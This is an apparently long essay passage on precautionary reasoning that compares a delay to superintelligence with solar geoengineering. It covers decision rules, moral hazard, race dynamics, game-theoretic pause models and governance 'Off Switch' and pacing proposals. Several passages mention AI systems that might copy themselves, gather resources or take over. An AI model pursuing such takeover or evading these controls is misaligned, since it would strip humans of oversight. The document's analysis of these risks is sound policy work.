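A temporary delay to superintelligence is a better fit, at least under the impersonal standard. The probabilities are unreliable, extinction is unacceptable, and getting the benefits a decade sooner matters little compared with what later generations could lose. Delay does not fully guarantee survival, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. The fit is worse under the person-affecting standard, because many people now alive would die waiting and so have good reason to care about what they would gain from an early launch.

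Steel's main criticism is that Gardiner's conditions describe easy decisions, in which rules that usually conflict with maximin agree with it. Delaying superintelligence is such a case, because minimax regret also favours delay under the impersonal standard. The conditions are still a useful check on people who appeal to the worst case, who must also show that their option avoids it and that little is lost by choosing that option.

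### Steel's consistency requirement

Steel proposes that the standard used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. If several precautions pass this test, decision-makers should choose the least costly. They can adjust how much evidence they require and how much harm counts as serious, but they have to apply the same standard to the threat and the precaution.

Suppose the standard is to avoid any course of action with a credible risk of human extinction above 1%. If credible estimates of the risk from launching superintelligence reach 10%, the standard rules out launching it, even to protect humanity from other threats. It permits a worldwide ten-year pause, because Toby Ord's estimate of 7% a century for those threats comes to about 0.7% over ten years. It rules out a century-long pause, and also a pause by one company that would almost certainly let a more dangerous rival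 launch first.

The result depends on which harm people want to avoid. If the standard instead forbids any course likely to result in hundreds of millions of deaths, it rules out the ten-year pause too, because more than 600 million people would die during it. Steel's requirement exposes double standards, but it gives no basis for choosing between the person-affecting and impersonal standards.

Hartzell-Nichols (2012) argues in *Precaution and Solar Radiation Management* that any solar geoengineering that threatens catastrophe cannot be a proper precaution against climate catastrophe. This is a strong argument against a programme that masks 2°C of warming while emissions stay high. But a ban fails the same test if it leaves the world facing a catastrophe that geoengineering might have prevented. Steady emission cuts pass the test easily. A small programme alongside them might also pass, since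 Tang and Kemp think a well-coordinated one would carry negligible risk.

### Comparing ranges

Decision-makers who can set limits on the probabilities do not need to assume the worst. They can compare the range of credible launch risks with the range of credible break-even risks:

- Intervene if the highest credible launch risk is below the lowest credible break-even risk.
- Refrain if the lowest credible launch risk is above the highest credible break-even risk.
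- Otherwise, treat the comparison as unsettled.

Sunstein recommends the same kind of reasoning for regulation. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it without waiting for a more precise estimate.

The table applies the method to earlier figures. For superintelligence, it uses an assumed range of credible launch risks from 10% (the bottom of Amodei's range) to 50% (Hinton's figure).

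| Decision | Launch risk | Break-even risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation against smallpox, rejecting Massey's figures | 0.5% to 2% | 5.6% to 10.6% | Intervene |
| Superintelligence, existing people, no discounting | 10% to 50% | 77% to 97% | Intervene |
| Superintelligence, existing people, 3% discounting | 10% to 50% | 7% to 44% | Unsettled |
| Superintelligence, to remove other extinction threats this century | 10% to 50% | 2% to 7% | Refrain |

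The second row assumes at least a 10% chance that success would bring 1,400 years of life, and it does not rule out waiting. People should choose a standard before they set the ranges, because combining all three superintelligence rows would give a break-even risk of 2% to 97%, which is too wide a range to guide a decision.

The same method works for the yearly chance that an aerosol programme will fail permanently. In Estrada and colleagues' high-emissions scenario, injection was the better choice only if that chance stayed below a threshold of between about 0.5% and 4.5%, depending on how quickly the warming returned. If credible estimates of the risk ranged from 0.1% to 2% a year, the comparison would be inconclusive. If backup systems reliably kept the risk below 0.4%, the comparison would favour injection.

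Comparing only the ends of two ranges can also make a clear choice look uncertain. Suppose a weak form of advanced AI would have a launch risk of 1% and a break-even risk of 7%, while a powerful form would have a launch risk of 40% and a break-even risk of 90%. The two risks' ranges overlap, but launching is better than never launching in both cases because the launch risk is below the break-even risk. When one assumption affects both numbers, analysts should compare them separately for each version of that assumption.

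The decision depends heavily on which estimates count as credible. If every published figure for AI counts, the highest launch risk is above 95%, and even the second row is unsettled. Hopster, who has developed a precautionary principle for climate uncertainty, notes that scholars agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility to justify precaution. An estimate should at least come with a plausible account of how the harm would happen and some evidence for it. Analysts should apply the same test to reassuring estimates, or they will narrow the range from only one side.

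An unsettled comparison is a reason to look for evidence that would separate the ranges. It doesn't favor refraining, because refraining is one of the options being compared. If the decision cannot wait, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding the worst case. Decision-makers can often answer both questions roughly without any probabilities.

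### Could a nuclear test ignite the atmosphere?

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to decide how much to trust a reassuring calculation. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing enough heat to spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this was extremely unlikely.

Teller later studied the question in more detail with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. A reaction could spread only if fusion heated the air faster than the air lost energy as radiation. They calculated both rates and found that the losses were greater at every temperature, even assuming that fusion happened very readily. The bombs then planned also could not heat enough air to the temperatures at which the two rates were closest.

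The physicists were less certain about the assumptions behind the calculation. Häggström notes that they end their report by mentioning the complexity of the argument and the lack of satisfactory experiments. The report is dated 1946, the year after the first test, but they had done earlier calculations.

The chance that a risk estimate is wrong can matter more than the estimate itself. Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation contains a serious error and the true risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about eleven in a million, and about ten of those eleven come from the possible error. The highest credible launch risk should include the chance of such errors.

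The physicists also had to consider the danger of not building the bomb, because in 1942 they feared that Germany would build one first. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, later recalled thinking that even a Nazi victory would be better than a real chance of ending humanity. He reportedly would have stopped the project if the risk had been above about three in a million. With roughly 2.3 billion people then alive, a risk at that limit meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

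Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Trinity test. The war with Japan continued, but the original reason for accepting the risk was gone. By then the project had its own momentum, and its leaders' confidence in the physics mattered more than any new comparison of the alternatives. The physicists were right that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but the good outcome does not show that they had checked enough. A decision to accept a risk because of a rival should lapse when the rival drops out, unless someone makes a new case for taking the risk.

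### Who has to prove what

Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and said that further research was needed, but released it anyway. Häggström argues that before deploying a model, AI developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that supporters of an activity who bear the burden of proof need only meet a stated standard of evidence. Critics sometimes object that nobody can prove a new technology completely safe, which the encyclopedia calls a misunderstanding of this requirement. It also gives a practical reason for placing the burden on supporters. A company that may sell a product until someone proves it dangerous has little reason to look for dangers, whereas a company that needs approval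 has to produce the evidence.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) also proposes testing the people who approve a system. Each decision-maker would sign a statement that they understand the safety case well enough to decide, and would have to show that they can explain it, challenge it and predict what follows from it. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. These requirements would make it harder to approve a launch based on a long document that nobody fully understands. The proposal is at an early stage, and Barrett and colleagues have not yet given the tests to real decision-makers.

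When refusing is also dangerous, it is unfair to demand proof of safety from only one side. No one could show that either aerosol injection or 2.7°C of warming is safe in absolute terms. It makes more sense for each side to support the claims its case depends on. Advocates of an intervention should provide evidence about the launch risk, which they usually control and understand best. Opponents should provide evidence that the world would be better off without the intervention, including evidence for any emission cuts or medical advances they are counting on. Because extinction would be permanent, a developer of superintelligence should meet a much higher standard than a government proposing a small aerosol programme that it could phase out.

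### Status quo bias and the reversal test

People may also prefer the present situation because they are used to it. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite, among other evidence, a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose between combinations of price and reliability. In a group with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3% preferred their own service, and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

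Bostrom and Ord developed the reversal test for debates about raising human intelligence. Anyone who thinks raising it would be bad should ask whether lowering it would be good. If both changes seem bad, they need to explain why the present level is about right. Sometimes they can, so the test shifts the burden of proof but doesn't settle the question.

Someone who opposes cooling the planet by 0.3°C could ask whether 0.3°C of extra warming would be good. If both changes seem bad, a reasonable explanation is that people have built their farms and cities for roughly the present climate. But that climate will not last under current policies. Preserving today's temperature might require putting particles in the stratosphere, and keeping them out means accepting more warming. This test cannot settle whether today's temperature or a particle-free stratosphere is the status quo worth protecting,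 but it does show that a critic who wants to preserve today's temperature needs a different objection to particles, such as the danger of depending on them.

A second version, the double reversal test, is for situations in which something outside people's control is changing the status quo. The encyclopedia entry *Reversal test* gives the example of a country that improves its health services to offset a disease that threatens to shorten lives. If people would not want to dismantle the improvements once the disease disappeared, perhaps they should have made them even without the disease.

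Suppose governments injected aerosols to offset 0.3°C of natural warming, and that warming later reversed. Many people would want to phase out the aerosols, because someone would have to maintain them and stopping suddenly would be dangerous. Their reluctance to use aerosols in the first place may therefore reflect those dangers rather than a bias.

With AI, the status quo is continued development, so status quo bias could favour carrying on. People who oppose a pause could ask whether they would restart development at today's speed if every company had already stopped. Someone who would neither stop nor restart may just be accepting whatever is happening. But people can have good reasons for wanting AI to stay near its present level. Less capable systems would be less useful, and much more capable ones might be able to take over, a risk the test cannot measure.

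### Harms that nobody has thought of

A new intervention might cause harms that no one has foreseen. Nassim Taleb and colleagues, quoted by Sunstein, argue that not having observed harm doesn't show there is no risk, because "Nature is much richer than any model of it." *Uncertainty*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, rejects geoengineering altogether on similar grounds, arguing that it would increase both uncertainty and the risk of ruin. *Renewing the Precautionary Principle for the Development of Complex System Technologies* (Nicholson, 2022) claims only that some complex technologies, including solar geoengineering, add more uncertainty and threaten worse harms than going without them.

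In *Picking Our Poison*, a conditional defence of geoengineering, the philosopher Freiman (2022) replies that climate change also threatens long-term, unforeseen harms, so the mere possibility of unknown harms would not rule out geoengineering if it were the last way to avoid a climate catastrophe. Davies and Vinders similarly complain that a report by the European Commission's ethics advisers treated the unknown risks of geoengineering as a reason for caution but did not consider that delaying large experiments could make the technology available too late.

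Freiman is right that unknown harms exist on both sides, but one side may have more of them. The best guide to which side has more is how far each path would take the world from conditions people have already experienced. Cooling of a few tenths of a degree would be less than Pinatubo caused, though it would last much longer, and it would keep temperatures closer to those of recent decades. Warming of 2.7°C would take humanity well outside the climate in which civilisation developed. For a small programme, unknown harms may therefore count as much against refusing as against starting. A programme that masked 2°C would combine an unfamiliar layer of particles with an unfamiliar amount of carbon dioxide, so Nicholson's argument is much stronger in that case.

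The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar hazards is even stronger for superintelligence. A ten-year delay would mostly prolong hazards that people understand well, such as ageing and disease, but nobody has lived alongside a system that could outthink all of humanity. The contrast weakens as the delay grows, because a century without superintelligence could bring weapons and other technologies that nobody has yet imagined.

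## How preparing an intervention changes the alternative to it

Suppose a disease kills 1,000 people a year, and researchers start work on a drug that would halve the deaths. If people hear about the drug, take fewer precautions and fall ill 20% more often, 600 will die each year with the drug instead of 500. If the drug then fails its trials and people keep their new habits, 1,200 will die each year, 200 more than if the researchers had never started.

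The effect could also go the other way. If the drug has frightening side effects, people may take more care to avoid needing it. In both cases, a description of the no-intervention path written before preparation began may be out of date by the time people decide whether to intervene.

### Would geoengineering weaken mitigation?

Economists call it moral hazard when protection against a loss leads people to take greater risks. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the 'moral hazard' argument* gives the example of a shop owner who is well insured against theft and so takes less care to lock up at night. Critics of solar geoengineering fear that governments, companies and voters would treat it as insurance and cut emissions more slowly. In *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, the economist Gernot Wagner calls this effect "clearly real" and expects vested interests to exploit it,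 but he does not consider it a reason to avoid research.

Some slowing of emissions cuts could be sensible. If particles are going to hold temperatures down, an extra tonne of carbon dioxide does less harm, and even an ideal government would tax it a little less. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *The Geoengineering Put*, estimate this effect with an economic model in which a vulnerable country's threat to act alone eventually leads to geoengineering. In the model, just expecting geoengineering lowers today's ideal carbon tax by about 3.4% and raises the value of fossil fuel companies by 6.5%. At very high concentrations of carbon dioxide, the ideal tax can be higher with geoengineering than without it, because each extra tonne would make a termination shock worse.

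Under the model's main assumptions, which include a 0.5% yearly chance of permanent failure, people are better off with geoengineering even after this response. But in the model, an ideal planner sets the tax. A real government under pressure from fossil fuel companies could cut back by much more than 3.4%.

### How much cooling would be lost

Hartzmark and Shue use a simple formula for warming, T = 2.3 log₂(S/280), where S is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million (ppm). Today's 427 ppm gives 1.4°C of warming, and the 2.7°C expected under current policies corresponds to about 632 ppm.

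Suppose a programme masks 0.5°C of warming in 2100, and the prospect of it leads countries to add 10% more carbon dioxide to the air than they otherwise would (the 10% is invented). The concentration then reaches 652 ppm, and the underlying warming is 2.8°C. People experience 2.3°C of warming instead of the expected 2.2°C, so weaker mitigation has cancelled about a fifth of the cooling. By Harding and colleagues' central estimate, the programme prevents about 160,000 deaths a year from heat and cold instead of 200,000.

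Countries would have to add about 50% more carbon dioxide to cancel all the cooling. A smaller increase would still leave the world cooler than it would have been, but only while the programme runs. If the programme ended, warming would rise to 2.8°C, which is hotter than if nobody had planned the programme. Operators could instead inject more particles to reach the original target of 2.2°C. They would then be masking 0.6°C of warming, so a sudden stop would cause a larger shock. SRM360's *Could SRM undermine emissions cuts?* adds that delays to mitigation would commit future generations to cooling the planet for longer.

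### What surveys have found

In most studies of moral hazard, researchers tell people about geoengineering and then measure how much they care about cutting emissions. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind with 2,284 Americans. One group read about climate change and solar geoengineering, a second about climate change and ordinary mitigation, and a third about racism. Everyone also read about abortion and gene editing, to hide the study's purpose. Participants could then donate money they had earned in the experiment, open a link to a climate petition, and say whether they supported a carbon tax.

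The text about geoengineering had no detectable effect. Of those who read it, 15.4% gave to a climate charity, compared with 14.3% of those who read about mitigation and 14.8% of those who read about racism. Support for a carbon tax averaged 3.7 out of 5 in the geoengineering group and 3.8 in the other two. The experiment was large enough to rule out a change of more than about five percentage points in the share donating, but not a smaller one.

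Earlier results were mixed. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo cite one American study in which reading about geoengineering reduced support for mitigation, another in which it increased support for a carbon tax, and a British study in which it had no effect on willingness to pay taxes. More recent work mostly finds little change. *Balanced messaging about solar geoengineering does not reduce average support for emissions* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) found no average effect among 2,509 US residents, although support for decarbonisation may have risen among groups that were initially less supportive. Merk and Wagner tested messages on about 340,000 Facebook users and found little evidence of an effect in either direction, except when the messenger or wording was extreme.

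Wording may explain some of the disagreement. SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* describes a study in which support for mitigation fell when researchers called geoengineering a "great solution" that needed little else alongside it, but not when they presented it neutrally. Balanced texts are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if an oil company advertised geoengineering as a reason to keep burning oil.

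These studies suggest that simply informing the public is unlikely to do much harm. They provide much less evidence about companies and governments, which make most of the important decisions. SRM360's *Facts and Myths* warns that the effect on emissions would be hard to determine even afterwards, because nobody could observe the same world without geoengineering.

### What happens when people play for money

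Surveys also don't show how people respond to each other. In *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023), 104 people played a game in groups of four. Each group had 200 tokens, worth real money, and faced a disaster that would destroy whatever the players kept. Each token a player gave to a shared fund protected 1% of everyone's remaining tokens, so a group that gave 100 protected all the rest.

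In some groups, any single player could use geoengineering for free if the group gave fewer than 100 tokens. Everyone kept their remaining tokens if it worked and lost them all if it failed. The players knew the chance of success before deciding how much to give.

| Chance that geoengineering works | Average given by a group | Groups that gave enough to be safe | Players who chose geoengineering when they could |
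|---|---|---|---|
| Not available | 78 tokens | 8% | – |
| 90% | 65 tokens | 8% | 80% |
| 50% | 93 tokens | 36% | 15% |
| 30% | 92 tokens | 33% | 3% |
| 10% | 95 tokens | 39% | 7% |

Players gave significantly more when geoengineering was available, unless it was 90% likely to work. Purely self-interested players who were indifferent to risk would have given the same or less. Cherry and colleagues suggest that players feared someone else would use it. This fear was reasonable, because if each player has a 15% chance of choosing geoengineering, there is almost an even chance that at least one of four will.

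The result is less reassuring for a well-designed programme. Supporters of moderate aerosol injection think it would probably work. If they are right, it is most like the 90% case, where contributions did not rise and may have fallen. The game also had no equivalent of fossil fuel companies, which would profit from delay.

Fear of moral hazard can itself affect decisions. *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* describes a game in which one player acted as a policymaker who could use geoengineering on behalf of the group. Kline (2022), in *New paper on moral hazard and geo-engineering*, reports that mitigation did not fall when geoengineering was available, but policymakers were reluctant to use it because they expected mitigation to fall. A mistaken belief in moral hazard could stop people from using an intervention that would help.

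### How a threat could strengthen an agreement

The prospect of geoengineering could also lead countries to cut emissions more. In a 2012 game-theoretic model by Adam Millard-Ball, summarised by Finus (2022), countries that have agreed to cut emissions threaten to use geoengineering if any of them leaves the agreement. If the side effects would be bad enough, they all stay and none of them uses it.

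Suppose a country would save 5 units by leaving the agreement but suffer 2 units of extra climate damage, for a net gain of 3. If its departure also led to geoengineering that caused it a net harm of 4 units, it would lose 1 unit overall and should stay. The threat has to be believable, though, and the remaining countries would not carry it out if geoengineering would hurt them more than unchecked warming.

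Fabre and Wagner, in *Availability of risky geoengineering can make an ambitious climate mitigation agreement*, consider a negotiation in which the world gets high mitigation only if every country agrees to it. The countries most exposed to warming prefer high mitigation, then geoengineering, then low mitigation. The least exposed prefer low mitigation, then high mitigation, then geoengineering. Without geoengineering, the least exposed countries can refuse high mitigation and get low mitigation. Once the most exposed can credibly threaten to cool the planet, the alternative to high mitigation becomes geoengineering, which every country likes less.

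The threat works only while some countries fear geoengineering and others would still use it. In a longer version of the paper, Fabre and Wagner point out that research could destroy this balance. If it shows that geoengineering is safe, countries will use it instead of cutting emissions. If it shows that geoengineering would be catastrophic, the threat will no longer be credible and mitigation will fall back to a low level. This is a weak argument against research because it requires governments to base climate policy on a danger they have chosen not to understand. Hartzmark and Shue note that opponents of geoengineering also have a reason to want research, since a country suffering from extreme heat will hold back only if it learns that cooling the planet would harm it more than warming would.

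These models show that moral hazard is not inevitable, but they aren't evidence that the threat is working today, and emissions are still rising. A vulnerable country might also lack the aircraft to carry out its threat, or fear retaliation from stronger countries.

### "If we don't build it, others will"

Supporters of geoengineering worry that others will fail to act, whereas many AI developers argue that if they don't build superintelligence, someone more dangerous will. The developers' argument depends on four premises, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

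In September 2025, about a month before a public call to prohibit superintelligence, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to build it, with over $53 billion of investment. Critics of a moratorium cite this plan to argue that others would build superintelligence anyway. The plan is good evidence that Alibaba wants to build superintelligence while American companies are also trying to, but much weaker evidence that China would allow Alibaba to continue if the United States stopped and offered a deal.

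The argument for launching before a less careful rival does depends on how soon that rival could launch. Suppose that a launch now would carry a 10% risk if a careful developer did it and 15% if a rival did, and that safety research available to both reduces these risks by a tenth each year. A rival half a year behind would launch at a risk of 14.2%. One four years behind would launch at just under 10%, so letting that rival go first would be no more dangerous than the careful developer launching now. The leading developers are only months apart, which supports the argument in their case, but it does not apply to a rival who is years behind.

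People often confuse the argument that a rival would build its systems less safely with the fear that the rival would gain too much power. A government could reasonably dread a rival's victory even if both projects were equally likely to lose control of their systems. The government would then have a reason to care who wins, but not evidence that winning would reduce the risk of extinction.

A careful developer that joins a race can make its rivals faster or more reckless. Rivals may copy a leading company's methods, steal its models or attract investors who now believe that the technology is possible, and competition can lead everyone to skip precautions. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the careful developer finishes first and 15% if its rival does, and the careful developer has a 60% chance of finishing first if it joins. If the rival's risk stays at 15%, joining gives a total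 risk of 12% (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 15%), which is better than letting the rival launch alone. If the competition raises the rival's risk to 25%, the total rises to 16%, so joining makes the world less safe even though the rival was more dangerous and certain to launch anyway.

### When states would prefer to pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to work out when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the October 2025 call for a prohibition.

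In the game, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or to pause. If a state that races wins, there is a 15% chance that its superintelligence causes a catastrophe for both. A state that pauses gives up speed to remove that risk. Winning safely is worth 1, and a safe win by the rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W is 1 if the winner takes everything and 0 if losing is just as good as winning. A catastrophe is worth −C, and C can be far greater than 1.

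Let L be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, which is 50% if they are evenly matched. If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause when

C > (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))L − 1.

If the rival races, it does better to pause when

C > (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)L − 1.

B is the speed advantage from racing. It equals 0.15/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. If σ is 0.1, racing against an evenly matched rival who has paused raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

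The table applies these formulas to a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with σ = 0.1. In the last column, the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice.

| Outcome | Evenly matched | Clear frontrunner |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption: both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Trust: both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
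| Subversion: the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony: both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

Pausing can therefore be rational too. If two evenly matched states think a catastrophe would be five times as bad as victory would be good, each should pause if it trusts the other to do the same. Diplomacy and inspections can then change the outcome without changing what either state wants. Sharing the benefits of superintelligence would also help. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the two thresholds for evenly matched states drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9.

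The model makes pausing look better than it is in some ways. In the model, any pause, however short, removes all the danger, and the state that pauses can still win. It also leaves out people who die while waiting for better medicine, so someone who follows the person-affecting standard would need a higher C before choosing to pause.

The 15% matters even more because states act on the risk they believe in. Suppose two evenly matched governments think racing carries only a 1% risk but brings the same advantage in speed. The thresholds rise to about 38 and 171, and both governments may race even if they think extinction would be thirty times as bad as victory would be good. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing, citing open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. These are evidence that more people take the danger seriously, but a government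 that funds a safety institute can still race.

### How a pause could backfire

Preparing to pause AI development also changes what happens without a pause. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways that a pause, or even a campaign for one, could make things worse. Work might move to secret projects or less cooperative countries. If the rules exempted national security, it might move to the military, with less public oversight. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively when the pause ended, leaving people no time to adapt. A pause that came too early could seem pointless and make people unwilling to accept another one when it mattered.

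Weak enforcement rewards cheats, but strengthening it could require a system of control that makes the world more authoritarian. Bostrom does not estimate how likely these outcomes are, and he accepts that a failed campaign might still do some good, for example by attracting money for safety research.

Bostrom thinks the risks depend on who pauses. A leading developer that uses up its lead on extra precautions needs no new authority, and its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but brings more of the side effects. A worldwide ban could stop work from moving abroad, though it would be the hardest to lift. He is more open to a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

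Some of these dangers depend on how well governments prepare. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that governments can make a safe pause possible by first building an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and stop dangerous AI development. Governments could build it before agreeing on whether to use it. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers extinction the likely result of the present course of AI development. They hope the Off Switch would lead to a worldwide halt, lasting until researchers could justify confidence that it was safe to continue.

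They compare this plan with a US government race for control of AI, continued private development under light regulation, and a standoff in which countries sabotage each other's projects. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low with an Off Switch and a halt, medium with the standoff, and high with the other two. These ratings are their own judgements, based on the assumption that the halt holds.

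The Off Switch deals well with the worry that work would move elsewhere, because training the most advanced systems takes many thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. It deals less well with the danger of a sudden jump afterwards. If better algorithms let developers train dangerous systems with far fewer chips, inspectors would have to monitor many more computers, and the system of control that worries Bostrom would have to grow. Barnett and Scher themselves see a medium risk that a halt would lock in a bad political order.

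### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Like the Off Switch, these tools would give governments an option they don't have now.

The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, as did Elon Musk. In November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed legislation for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

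A wait of 60 to 90 days would cut the launch risk by 18% to 26% under Bostrom's most optimistic assumption about safety progress once a system exists, but by only 2% to 3% if the risk fell by 10% a year. The wait may be most useful for giving evaluators time to find a reason to stop, which helps only if the government then uses its power to block training. Repeated waits could also use up a lead of a few months over foreign developers, so the proposal would work much better alongside the international tools that the employees asked for.

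David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, often by making it harder for new companies to compete. The objection has some force, because large companies can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than small ones. But it concerns how the rules are written and is not evidence that the present speed is safe, so lawmakers could respond by applying the rules only to the most capable systems and having independent bodies set the tests.

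Support from competitors also weakens the claim that others will race whatever happens. Companies that say they would slow down together are describing the Trust outcome, in which each would stop if it could rely on the rest. But saying so doesn't commit them to anything, and a binding rule would show whether they meant it.

### Recalculating the comparison

A decision-maker can allow for all these effects by describing three futures instead of two. In the first, nobody prepares the intervention. In the second, people prepare it but never use it. In the third, they prepare it and use it. The decision to prepare requires comparing the first future with the other two, and the later decision to use the intervention requires comparing the second with the third.

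In the earlier climate example, warming in 2100 is 2.7°C if nobody prepares, 2.8°C if countries relax their efforts but the programme never starts, and 2.3°C if it goes ahead. Once countries have relaxed, deployment lowers the temperature by 0.5°C. But someone deciding whether to prepare has to compare both possible results of preparing with 2.7°C. Judged by temperature alone, preparing is worthwhile only if the chance of deployment is more than about one in five. If the threat of geoengineering instead strengthened mitigation, so that warming without deployment was 2.6°C, preparing would help even if the programme never started.

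For AI, the same test can separate a good reason to continue from a good reason to start. The careful developer in the earlier example faced a 15% risk if it stayed out and a 16% risk if it joined, so it should have stayed out. Suppose it joined anyway and the rival began to rush. If the developer now quits and the rival keeps rushing, the risk is 25%, so continuing looks safer. The developer can truthfully say that stopping would make things worse, although it created that situation by joining. Before relying on the 25%, it should find out whether the rival would slow down if the developer did.

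## Whether being the lesser evil makes an intervention permissible

Many people who defend research into solar geoengineering dislike the idea of using it. They make a lesser-evil argument, which defends a harmful act on the ground that every available alternative is worse. Such an argument also assumes that people may do something bad because the alternatives are worse, and philosophers disagree about that.

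### The case for arming the future

The atmospheric chemist and Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen revived interest in geoengineering in 2006 with an article on injecting sulphur into the stratosphere. He thought cutting emissions was by far the best response to climate change, but called efforts to do so "grossly unsuccessful" and the hope of decisive action "a pious wish". Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, sets out this reasoning in nine steps:

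1. Cutting emissions is by far the best way to deal with climate change.
2. The world has made little progress on it in the past fifteen years or so.
3. There is little reason to expect this to change soon.
4. Without very substantial progress, people may one day have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering, probably at least fifty years from now.
5. Both options are bad.
6. Geoengineering is less bad.
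7. So if people have to choose between them, they should choose geoengineering.
8. They won't be able to choose it unless serious research starts soon.
9. So serious research should start now.

Gardiner considers this argument stronger than two other common ones. The first is that geoengineering is cheap. People who say this usually count only the cost of delivering the sulphur, and Gardiner replies that nobody decides whether to have brain surgery by looking at the price of the knife. The second is that knowledge is worth having for its own sake. He objects that this would also justify counting the blades of grass in every garden in Washington State, and he considers preventing a catastrophe a much better reason for research.

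### Objections to the premises

Gardiner agrees that cutting emissions is best and that progress had been poor. Global emissions rose by almost 30% between 1990 and 2005. He is less willing to assume that progress will stay poor. Anyone who thinks mitigation, adaptation and cheap clean energy are all politically hopeless should explain why geoengineering research would do better. Research requires much less of governments, which explains why they might pay for it but not why they would use the results well.

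He also asks how likely the forced choice is, and whether geoengineering research would make it more likely by weakening mitigation. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm and geoengineering 60, and there is a 20% chance of an emergency. Without research, people could only endure the catastrophe, so the expected harm is 20 units. With research, they could choose geoengineering, and the expected harm falls to 12. But if the research raised the chance of an emergency above one in three, the expected harm would be more than the 20 units expected without it.

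People who rank the two evils seldom describe either in detail. Gardiner was considering a programme that would mask 2 to 6°C of warming. That is far larger than the moderate deployments that now look most promising, and his doubts about whether geoengineering would be the lesser evil are much more persuasive for a programme of that size than for a moderate one.

Because the emergency has not happened yet, people can also prepare for it in other ways. Someone who sees a child drowning in a pond should pull the child out, but someone who only fears such an accident can build a wall around the pond. Gardiner suggests a huge research effort to make clean energy very cheap, a reserve of solar panels for emergency use, or an international programme for climate refugees. These could reduce the need for geoengineering, but none could cool the planet within months. They are therefore a better argument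 for taking other measures alongside geoengineering research than for abandoning that research.

Gardiner's last objection is that "we" refers both to the present generation, which would cause the emergency, and to a later one, which would have to choose. If someone wrongly puts others in a terrible position, offering them an evil way out is not enough. The present generation might also owe them a large compensation fund, or have to take graver risks itself, perhaps by trying geoengineering in its own lifetime. It owes even more if it lets the crisis develop partly because it knows that others will be able to use geoengineering later. Research could be part of what it owes, but not all of it.

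### Why a convenient argument deserves suspicion

Gardiner calls climate change a "perfect moral storm" because poor countries suffer most but have little power over the countries that emit most, much of the damage falls on people not yet born, and moral theory offers little guidance on either problem. He thinks these conditions make well-off people today vulnerable to moral corruption, by which he means accepting weak moral arguments because they are convenient. The case for arming the future is very convenient because it lets people pay for some research, continue to emit, and feel that they have helped their descendants.

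This is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it does not show that any premise is false. The argument is not especially convenient for a poor person in Delhi who has emitted little and would be safer in a cooler world. Rejecting geoengineering can also be convenient for people in rich, cold cities such as Boston, where Harding and colleagues estimate that cooling would raise death rates.

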